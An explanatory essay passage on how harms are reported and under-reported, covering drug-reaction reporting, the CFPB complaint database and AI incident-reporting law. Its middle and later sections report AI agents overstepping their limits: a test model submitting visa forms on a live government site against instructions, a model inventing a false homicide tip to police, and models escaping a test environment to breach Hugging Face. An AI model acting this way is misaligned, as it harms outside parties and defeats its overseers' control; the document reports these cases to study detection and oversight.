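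In the 2009 review, 67% of the studies found doctors who waited to report because they thought it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible. The same share found doctors who believed that a single case could add nothing to medical knowledge. Both beliefs discourage doctors from reporting the single, uncertain cases that the system exists to combine.

Fear keeps some people from reporting. In 72% of the studies, doctors worried about looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion. Users of other products may have more to lose. An employee may be afraid to complain about the software that schedules her shifts because her manager bought it. A man reporting that a chatbot encouraged his delusions has to tell a stranger that he had them.

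Patients who do not report have similar reasons. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies to review. In ten of them, patients did not report because they did not know, for instance, what to report or where. Reporting also varied with age, and better-educated patients were more likely to report.

People also stop reporting when nothing happens as a result. Someone who has pressed YouTube's "Not interested" button for a year and still gets the same videos has little reason to fill in a longer form. A bank customer who complains to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can at least expect an answer from the bank. The easiest improvement for most administrators would be to reply to people who report, and to tell them later what changed as a result.

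### How silence distorts comparisons

Groups report harms at different rates, so an administrator cannot estimate total harms by multiplying all its counts by twenty, as it could if everyone reported one harm in twenty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefits office uses an automated system to assess claims from two groups of 10,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 400 | 800 |
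| Share of them who report it | 10% | 3% |
| Reports received | 40 | 24 |

Group B suffers twice as many errors but sends fewer reports, so an office that relied on the reports would send its investigators to the wrong group. A statistical test cannot correct this, because the reports contain no information about the people who did not report. In Dai and colleagues' test, the guarantee of β/b holds only if the administrator allowed for this difference in reporting rates when choosing b.

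The groups that report least are often those with the least time, education or confidence in officials, and they may also be the groups a product harms most. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a study of 20,854 German reports, warns that under-reporting may differ between age groups. Toddlers, for example, depend on someone else to notice a reaction and report it.

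### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

When a neighbourhood sends few reports of fallen trees, city governments also cannot tell whether few trees fell there or residents did not report them. Liu and Garg, in *Equity in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), found a way to distinguish between these explanations without knowing how many trees fell. They used more than 100,000 reports from residents to New York City's parks department.

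The method depends on several people reporting the same incident. Suppose residents report a fallen branch at an average rate of λ reports a day for as long as it lies there. The city does not know when the branch fell, so it cannot see how long the first report took. But once the first report has arrived, the city knows that the branch exists. It can count the days until an inspector comes and the number of further reports in that time:

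λ ≈ duplicate reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection

The count has to exclude the first report. Every branch in the records has one by definition, so including it would make reporting look faster than it is.

If reports arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per day, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ days. A branch that would otherwise lie for D days before somebody dragged it away has a 1 − e^(−λD) chance of being reported. The table shows an invented example in which two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported branches, inspectors take five days to reach each one, and an unreported branch also disappears after five days.

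| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported branches | 100 | 100 |
| Days of observation | 500 | 500 |
| Duplicate reports | 250 | 50 |
| λ, reports per day | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average wait for the first report | 2 days | 10 days |
| Chance that a branch is ever reported | 92% | 39% |
| Estimated number of fallen branches | 109 | 254 |

The two neighbourhoods look identical in a count of reported branches, yet B probably had more than twice as many.

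In the real data, Liu and Garg found that residents' readiness to report incidents differed substantially between parts of New York and between areas of different socioeconomic status. These differences remained after they allowed for incident characteristics, so a dangerous branch could go unreported for longer in one area than in another only because of who lived nearby. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2024), Liu, Bhandaram and Garg later applied the method to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago and again found disparities.

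The estimate goes wrong if the first report changes what other people do. A resident who sees on an app that someone has already reported the branch may not bother to report it, which would make people in the neighbourhood look less likely to report than they are. The method also uses only incidents that got at least one report. Branches on busy streets attract more reports than those in back lanes, so the recorded branches overstate how readily people report the rest.

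For consumer products, the method suits incidents that several people witness, such as a payment system failing in a shop or a navigation app sending drivers to a closed bridge. It doesn't suit a chatbot's wrong answer to one tenant, because nobody else saw it.

### When publicity inflates the count

Reports can also increase when the harm has not. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the formulation sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The country had received 14 reports about the drug in the thirty years before the change, and the rate of reporting rose almost 2,000-fold in the eighteen months after it (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare*, 2009). Newspapers and television covered the complaints heavily. In a later study, Faasse and colleagues compared reports from before and after television items and found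 that reports of the symptoms mentioned on air increased more than reports of other symptoms.

Some of those patients may have reacted to the new tablets, since thyroid patients can be sensitive to small changes in dose. Publicity also helps when it tells people that a symptom they had put down to age might have another cause. Reports that surge after a broadcast are therefore still worth taking seriously, but the surge is a poor measure of how common the harm is.

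A few very determined people can have the same effect on the number of complaints as a television programme. Dourado and Russell, in *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (2016), found that 6,852 of the 8,760 noise complaints that Reagan National Airport received in 2015 came from one house in Washington, DC. Organised campaigns file complaints under more names, which are sometimes false.

An administrator can look for several signs that only reporting has changed.

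| What to check | If the harm has increased | If only reporting has increased |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm happened | Mostly recent dates | Dates stretching back years before the publicity |
| What people describe | Problems the news did not mention rise too | Mainly the problems in the news |
| Severity | Serious cases rise along with mild ones | Mostly mild cases |
| Who reports | Many separate people | A few people, or many with identical wording |
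| Records that need no report, such as hospital admissions | They rise | They stay flat |

No single check is conclusive. A new harm might be mild, and a serious one might take years to appear in hospital records. The last row usually gives the best evidence because publicity affects who is admitted to hospital less than it affects who fills in a form.

Rule changes can have the same effect as publicity. Reports to EudraVigilance, the European database of drug reactions, have increased. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the increase seems to come mainly from patients and other members of the public reporting non-serious reactions after the law changed in 2012. People also report reactions to new drugs differently from reactions to old ones. According to the German study of children, nobody can work out how much each of these influences contributes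 to the total number of reports.

One defence against campaigns of false reports is to require proof of purchase, such as an order number. This would stop many of them, but it would also discourage some honest people from reporting and exclude anyone harmed by a product they didn't buy.

### What silence costs

When few of the people harmed report it, a harm takes longer to discover, and more people are harmed in the meantime. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 and 1% of those affected report it. On average, one user in a million will then report the harm. By the rule of three, the product needs about 3 million users for a 95% chance of at least one report, and by then it will have harmed about 300 people.

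One report is seldom enough to count as a signal. The study of sodium zirconium cyclosilicate required at least three. A 95% chance of getting at least three reports requires slightly more than twice as many harmed people as a 95% chance of getting at least one. The table shows both cases for a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

| Reporting rate | Users needed for one report | People harmed by then | People harmed before three reports |
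|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 30 | 63 |
| 6% (Hazell and Shakir's median) | 500,000 | 50 | 105 |
| 1% | 3 million | 300 | 630 |

Small increases in the reporting rate matter most where the rate is lowest. Raising it from 1% to 2% halves the number of people harmed before the first report, from 300 to 150, while raising it from 50% to 51% makes almost no difference.

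These figures also assume that the one person who reports does so immediately, and that whoever reads the report recognises what it means. If the harm looks like an ordinary headache, even three reports would go unnoticed.

### Harms that produce no complaint

A better form or a friendlier reply can get more users to report problems, but some harms would produce no useful reports even if every user were willing to write.

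The person harmed may not be a user. When a navigation app sends traffic down a side street to save drivers time, the residents have to live with the noise. They may complain to the council, but the app's developer has no reason to ask them for a rating. Similarly, if a flattering chatbot tells a user that they don't owe a friend an apology after a quarrel, the friend may be harmed, but the chatbot's developer has no reason to ask the friend for feedback.

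Harm may also appear too late for a user's report to give early warning. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, commonly appears thirty or forty years after a person breathes in the fibres. By then the patient has probably changed jobs, the employer may have closed, and the product has been widely used in buildings for decades. A report at that point can still help to establish the cause.

Some harms are spread so thinly that no individual can detect them. Suppose a pollutant raises people's lifetime risk of a common disease from 10% to 10.1%. Among a million people exposed, about 100,000 would have fallen ill anyway, and another 1,000 fall ill because of the pollutant. Neither the patients nor their doctors can tell which cases it caused. Similarly, hardly anyone will report a billing fault that takes 2p a month, even though it costs ten million customers a total of £2.4 million a year.

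Finally, people may like the thing that harms them, such as flattery. They can also think their own work is going better than it is. Becker, Rush and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% is out of date. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason for caution when evaluating a product by asking people whether they find it useful.

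### How scientists found the damage from CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) presented nearly all of these obstacles. Chemists at General Motors developed them around 1928 as refrigerator coolants, to replace gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison a household when they leaked. CFCs did not burn and were hardly toxic, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, air conditioners and foam. Customers surveyed about these products would have rated CFCs highly.

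The damage happened many kilometres above the users, in the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. A person who developed skin cancer because the ozone had thinned could not have traced it to hairspray, and might never have owned a can. Even if users had reported every harm they noticed, no aerosol maker would have received a complaint about ozone.

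The discovery began in the early 1970s, when the British scientist James Lovelock sailed to Antarctica and back with a detector he had invented that could find traces of CFCs. He found one of the compounds in the air wherever the ship went. Lovelock was interested in the gas because it might be useful for tracking the movement of air, and he wrote in 1973 that its presence constituted "no conceivable hazard".

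Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually became of the gas. In 1973 he and Mario Molina worked through the possibilities. Rain does not wash CFCs out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards for years. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

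Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions, then emerges unchanged and can start again. One atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, so even a tiny concentration of CFCs matters. Molina and Rowland published this finding in 1974, more than forty years after CFC production began and before anyone had observed the ozone loss.

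Andrews, who uses CFCs as one of four historical cases, calls this general approach projection. People use their understanding of physical, chemical or social systems to predict what will happen if an innovation spreads. Projection can work before anyone has been harmed, but someone with the right knowledge has to ask the question, as Rowland and Molina did for CFCs, though they neither used nor made them.

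The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 because Molina and Rowland had predicted that CFCs would gradually thin the ozone layer over the whole planet. Proof of severe damage came from another set of routine measurements. British scientists had recorded ozone from the ground at Halley Bay in Antarctica since 1957. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported a hole there that nobody had predicted. The amount of ozone overhead each October had fallen by about a third or more since the 1960s.

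A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software that processed its data flagged such extreme readings as suspect, and the scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. Measuring the right thing was again not enough, because the people who set up the system had decided in advance which values were believable.

### AI agents with no user watching

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing websites and filling in forms, so they can affect outsiders while no user is present. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A department official told them that the department had processed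 none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. The model then went to the website where the official form is normally found and submitted it there, despite instructions not to submit the form.

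The test had no user who could complain. The State Department might have noticed, but it handles millions of visa applications a year, and 20 incomplete ones look much like applications that people abandoned. Anthropic discovered the applications itself in late September, during a review of its models' actions that it had begun in July after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's technology had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that reviewers found the pattern by going through transcripts, the records of what the models had done. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. By then, the application from May had gone unnoticed for more than four months.

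The same review found that an AI model had sent a false report to a system for collecting reports from the public. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited several actions, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms.

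The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. Their filter screened out the false information, and with it their only clue that something odd was happening. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic considers the practical effects minimal, and the visa office and the police seem to have lost little. The episode matters more as evidence about detection. Each action left a full record on Anthropic's computers, but the company took months to find them because nobody was looking for that kind of behaviour. Outsiders know only about the cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

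### Partial remedies

A follow-up survey of randomly chosen users reaches people who would never file a report. Suppose a housing association surveys 2,000 tenants who used its chatbot and 1,200 reply. Sixty of them had received a wrong answer that harmed them, and three of those sixty had reported it, which suggests a reporting rate of 5%. With only three reporters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Even so, the association now knows that harmful wrong answers are common and that few of them reach its complaints file. If it surveys enough people in each group, it can also find out which groups rarely report harm.

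Britain's Drug Safety Research Unit, where Hazell and Shakir worked, has long used a similar method for new medicines. It used prescriptions to identify the first several thousand patients to receive a drug, then sent their doctors a form asking about every medical event since, whether or not the doctor suspected the drug. This way, doubt about the cause doesn't keep doctors from reporting an event. But only a little over half of the forms came back, and the patients whose forms were missing may have fared differently.

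Surveys work badly for rare harms, because finding a single case can take tens of thousands of replies. They also can't reveal harms that people have not noticed or do not consider harmful.

Relatives and other non-users can fill some of these gaps if the administrator lets them report. For example, a wife may see that her husband has stopped sleeping and talks to a chatbot all night, while he thinks he has never felt better. In Germany, patients' relatives may report drug reactions directly, and Dai and colleagues count the loved ones of ChatGPT's users among the people it affects.

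Around 1970, doctors in Boston were puzzled by a cluster of a very rare vaginal cancer in young women. The patients could not have reported the cancer as a side effect of a medicine they had never knowingly taken. The clue came from one patient's mother, who asked whether diethylstilbestrol, a hormone she had taken during pregnancy, could be responsible. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) then asked the other mothers and found that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug, compared with none of 32 mothers in a comparison group.

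Organisations that receive messages from AI agents are in a similar position. If agents put the responsible company's name on every form they submitted, a clerk who received a strange application would know whom to contact. This would work only if the agent, or the software around it, added the name every time.

When nobody can be expected to complain about a harm, someone has to measure it. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University attached measuring equipment to three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that two emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed software in those two that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Owners had no reason to complain because their cars drove well, and the people who breathed the exhaust could not tell one car's fumes from another's.

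For AI agents, active monitoring means keeping complete records and checking them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies ask developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and they count an agent's serious breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if no one outside the company is affected. Developers can also report near misses, which have no victim.

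A company's chance of finding a rare harm in those logs depends heavily on how it searches them. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks and wrongly submits a form in 20 of them. Someone who reads 1,000 transcripts at random has about a 2% chance of finding one of the 20. A simple program that lists every form the agent sends to an outside website would find them all, but only if somebody has thought to check forms. Anthropic says that in testing, its new tools blocked all the cases it described, but it built those tools after it knew about the cases.

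## What happens after a warning

Anthropic could block the wrongly submitted forms once it knew about them, because it controlled the software its models were using. People who detect a harm often lack that control and must persuade someone else to act. The American complaint system for banks and lenders shows how millions of reports can get answers without anyone acting on the patterns in them. AI developers have so far had few legal duties to respond to signs of harm or disclose them, though the EU, California and New York have begun to create some.

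### From signal to remedy

Suppose three tenants tell a housing association that its chatbot gave them the wrong deadline for clearing their arrears, and forty others complain that it loads slowly. Before staff know whether the reports are right, they have to triage them, or decide which to look at first. They consider how badly each problem could hurt someone, how many people it might reach, whether it is still happening, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The three reports about the deadline come first, because a tenant who misses it could lose her home.

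Next, they check whether the chatbot caused the problem. They read the three conversations, ask the chatbot the same questions again and compare its answers with the association's rules. This might take an afternoon, whereas the same check on a medicine can take years of work with hospital records.

Someone with authority then decides what to do, sometimes before the check is complete. Suppose staff see a 30% chance that the chatbot has a fault that misleads 20 tenants a week, and they need three weeks to find out. If they leave the chatbot running until then, it will mislead 0.3 × 20 × 3 = 18 tenants on average. They could switch off only its answers about arrears, which would mean some extra phone calls. A 30% chance easily justifies that, but might not justify shutting down the whole service.

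| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version, as with GPT-4o | The maker | It does not repair harm already done |
| Warning | The maker, a regulator, a client organisation or a charity | People may not read it or be able to act on it |
| Restriction to certain users or uses | The maker, a regulator, or a client organisation for its own staff | Some people lose a product that helped them |
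| Recall or withdrawal | The maker, or a regulator with the power to order it | Everyone who relied on the product loses it |

Finally, the administrator tells the people who reported a problem what it found and what changed. It should also tell the people who were harmed but never reported it. The housing association can search its records for every tenant who asked about arrears and write to them all, but a charity that collects complaints about the chatbot can reply only to the tenants who contacted it.

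A maker can take all these steps itself, but an outsider usually has to press others for a remedy, and good figures help. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collected pay data from rideshare drivers. Its statistics helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

### Complaints answered one at a time

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is good at getting people an answer. It nearly always forwards a complaint to the company within a day. The company then has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it sends an interim reply. Littwin (2016) calls settling disputes the most fundamental reason for an agency to process complaints, because the sums are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

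According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, and companies responded on time to 99.6% of those it forwarded. In 53% of cases, the company only gave an explanation. In 37%, it gave some relief other than money, such as correcting a record, and in less than 1% it paid money.

ProPublica (2026) reports that the credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant, listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She complained through the CFPB about the three big credit bureaus, which compile Americans' credit reports. Each replied that it had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents that showed otherwise, and replies like these can count as timely responses.

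Credit reporting made up 88% of the complaints in 2025, and companies gave non-monetary relief in 40% of the credit reporting cases they received. ProPublica sorted the complaints by company and found a large change that was not visible in that average. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the customer's favour in 2024, but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline. Nobody could have seen this pattern from a single complaint. The CFPB held all the data, but did not answer ProPublica's questions about the fall.

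### Did complaints lead to enforcement?

Dai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, insights from the complaint database have never triggered enforcement or legislation. The CFPB's own record shows that it did use patterns in complaints, at least until recently. In 2022 it published an analysis of how the three credit bureaus had responded to complaints. The bureaus had reported relief in less than 2% of the complaints covered in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. In *Your voices help drive our work*, the CFPB credited complaints with prompting reports on credit records, a joint letter about nursing home debts and an inquiry into "junk fees". In *Four million complaints*, it linked them to the start of a rulemaking process on medical debt and data brokers.

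None of these was an enforcement case. The closest candidate is RushCard, a prepaid card whose customers lost access to their money for more than a week in October 2015. After many of them described the problem, the CFPB announced that it was taking direct action, and it later ordered Mastercard and UniRush, the card's owner, to pay $13 million. Customers' reports evidently mattered, but they may have reached the agency through news coverage instead of the complaint form.

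Other cases are less convincing. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for improperly investigating credit report errors, a problem many people had complained about. But ProPublica notes that the agreement did not specifically mention how Equifax handled complaints sent through the agency. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process & Database* (2025) praises the agency's complaint database for helping to identify the worst offenders, but the one case it names, Wells Fargo's millions of fake accounts, began with a whistleblower.

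Dai and colleagues are therefore right that it is hard to trace a penalty directly to the database. But if they mean that the agency never acted on patterns in complaints, they are wrong. It has brought a dozen enforcement actions against consumer reporting companies since 2015, and complaints about that industry probably influenced its choice of targets.

The credit bureaus' behaviour also suggests that publishing a pattern of complaints works best when someone can enforce the law. After the CFPB's critical report in 2022, relief rates climbed to about ten times their 2020 level. In February 2025 a new acting director stopped nearly all the agency's work, and relief rates at TransUnion and Experian fell that year. Equifax, by then under a legally binding order to improve how it investigated disputes, mostly maintained its rate. The companies say that many complaints are illegitimate, and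 TransUnion says it changed how it handles those filed by third parties. But Equifax received a surge of complaints too, so the surge alone doesn't explain the difference well. Three companies are too few to show conclusively that enforcement made the difference.

### The complaint system at the end of 2026

The agency now has more complaints and fewer people to act on them. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that staff numbers fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. The agency has opened one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities; it previously opened between 8 and 56 a year. It has also proposed cutting its workforce by 67%, a plan still before the courts.

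Complaints to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. According to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026), the agency blames social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports. On its complaint form, the agency now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first. It may also let credit bureaus return complaints from people who have not done so, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). These changes could reduce abuse, but they also send people into the bureaus' internal systems, and the bureaus publish no figures on how many people those systems help.

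In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives, which are people's accounts in their own words. It argued that the narratives are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they needlessly harm companies' reputations. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replies that companies could always publish their side next to a narrative, and that the CFPB published a narrative only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer.

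Complaints can reveal a problem nobody knew about, even though the CFPB is right that they are unrepresentative. The agency continues to collect new narratives and share complaint information with other regulators, and old narratives remain public. But academics and journalists, who found several of the patterns in the data, lose easy access to the new narratives.

### Why makers ignore signals

Investigating complaints costs money. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items on credit reports, or about 222,000 items per worker. Over 250 eight-hour days, that is about half a minute per item. Workers presumably handled items in batches, and TransUnion has since added staff, but nobody can examine a disputed loan in half a minute. Credit bureaus also lose little by disappointing people, who cannot opt out of having their data collected and sold. A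 chatbot company has more to lose when users are unhappy, unless the thing they dislike also makes other users return.

Liability can also discourage a company from investigating incidents closely. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. This information would help prevent the next incident, but it would also help someone suing the company, and a company that never investigates has less to hand over. However, a company that bears no liability for a harm saves little by preventing it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, so companies mostly bear no responsibility when their AI agents, acting on their own, break into other people's computers.

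A company may also stay silent because no law clearly requires it to disclose a problem. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

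Outside monitors have fewer reasons to keep quiet, but they struggle to pay for the work. Someone has to read reports for as long as people use the product, while a grant usually lasts a few years. The benefits are spread over many people, most of whom never learn that a monitor protected them, so few would subscribe. Money from the maker would solve the problem, but the monitor would lose its independence. Public funding is steadier in principle, but a change of government can quickly weaken even an established agency, as happened recently to the CFPB.

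### What the law requires of AI makers

The EU's AI Act puts its main monitoring duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, which it calls providers. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and in some regulated products. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier developers.

| Rule | Who must act | What it covers | How fast | What an ordinary user can do |
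|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | Makers of high-risk systems | Collecting and analysing data on how the system performs | Throughout the system's life | Send the maker feedback, which it may use |
| EU, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Alert the maker or the organisation using the system |
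| EU, Article 85 | National authorities | Any suspected breach of the Act | No fixed deadline | Complain directly |
| EU, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Alert the maker |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report to a state office |
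| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents as in California | Within 72 hours | Alert the developer |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act calls for post-market monitoring, which means systematically collecting and reviewing evidence about a product already in use. The maker can gather this evidence from client organisations or other sources, and the article does not specifically require a channel for public complaints. Under Article 73, the maker must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It can send an incomplete report before it has finished checking the cause, and add to it later.

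Articles 72 and 73 have little practical force yet, because they cover almost no systems until the rules for high-risk systems apply. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

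Article 85, which has applied since August 2026, gives ordinary people their clearest way to complain. But a complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and only some of the Act is in force. A tenant could complain that a chatbot concealed that it was an AI. If it gave her the wrong deadline for paying her arrears, she would probably have no case under the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not guarantee the person an answer within a fixed time, whereas the CFPB's system does.

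California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. The public can use California's reporting channel, but few people will ever see an incident that meets the law's narrow definition. Fischer and Presta judge that no case of an AI agent escaping its limits has yet clearly met it.

No US federal law clearly requires such reports. In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. The detailed guidance that federal agencies published the same month is voluntary.

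### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on its own models, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI disclosed the breach, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. The breach is a useful test case because it was a serious failure of control with no reported injuries.

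California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. New York's law was not yet in force, and it would probably not have required a report either, because it uses essentially the same definition.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The relevant rule was Article 55 of the EU AI Act, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Fischer and Presta argue that it may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury or other listed harm. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident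 Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The notification still led to an investigation by the AI Office, which judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. California had no report that could prompt one. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it, and its limited scope left important questions open.

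An ordinary user could hardly have started the process in either place. Someone with files on Hugging Face could not have known that an AI agent was responsible until one of the companies disclosed it.

### Proposed reforms

GovAI wants to extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that happen while developers are training, testing or using a model internally. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would have to be reported even if no one was hurt. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. After an incident, developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them and that others in the industry learned from the failure.

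To reduce the fear of liability, GovAI suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. NASA's reporting system gives pilots a similar reason to report their own mistakes. The protection would need limits like those in aviation, or a reckless company could avoid the consequences of its carelessness by reporting quickly.

Matias and Zhang (2026), of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's RAISE Act regulates too small a part of the problem because it identifies risky models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would instead judge risk by how independently an AI agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local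 machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer whose model anyone can download cannot see what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the chain from developer to user.

They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some of these actors reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, common standards for describing incidents, and strong conflict-of-interest rules. Easier reporting could help ordinary users most. GovAI's seven recommendations concern developers, and none would give the public a new way to report.

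### The case against broader duties

Every extra duty takes staff time, which would burden small organisations most. A frontier developer can afford a team to investigate incidents, but a clinic or housing association that uses an AI agent may not have anyone who could reconstruct what the agent did. Matias and Zhang's proposal to extend duties along the whole chain would apply to many such organisations.

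Broad duties can also lead companies that fear a penalty for omissions to report everything, and Gailmard and her co-authors warned that an agency could then miss the dangerous events among the trivial ones. Large numbers of reports also take a lot of work to sort. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud and 302,000 as duplicates. Sorting these fairly is difficult because a careless filter also rejects honest complaints. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns, and both the CFPB and a House subcommittee have found that the credit bureaus' methods of identifying third-party complaints were too broad.

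The comparison is a stronger argument against an open channel for the public than against GovAI's proposals. The CFPB's huge volume of complaints came from millions of individuals and the firms acting for them, whereas only a few companies develop frontier models. But if those companies ran millions of agents, they could still produce a huge number of near misses if each blocked attempt to open a forbidden website counted as one. Regulators could ask for a full report on each serious near miss and only a monthly count of the rest, then ask for details if that count suddenly rose.

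## How user feedback compares with formal impact assessment

Complaints and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. An impact assessment forecasts a project's effects, usually before anyone approves or releases it, and some governments require organisations to do one. The assessment follows set steps and produces a document that a regulator, and often the public, can read. Consequence scanning has the same aim, but a team can do it in an hour and keep the results private.

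### How an assessment proceeds

Formal impact assessment was first used for environmental effects. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the likely environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead, and many other countries have passed similar laws. Technology assessment developed at about the same time. From 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment advised American legislators on the wider effects of new technologies. It studied whole fields of technology, while an environmental assessment usually concerns one project in one place. Assessments of AI mostly follow the environmental model, with an organisation examining a particular system before using it.

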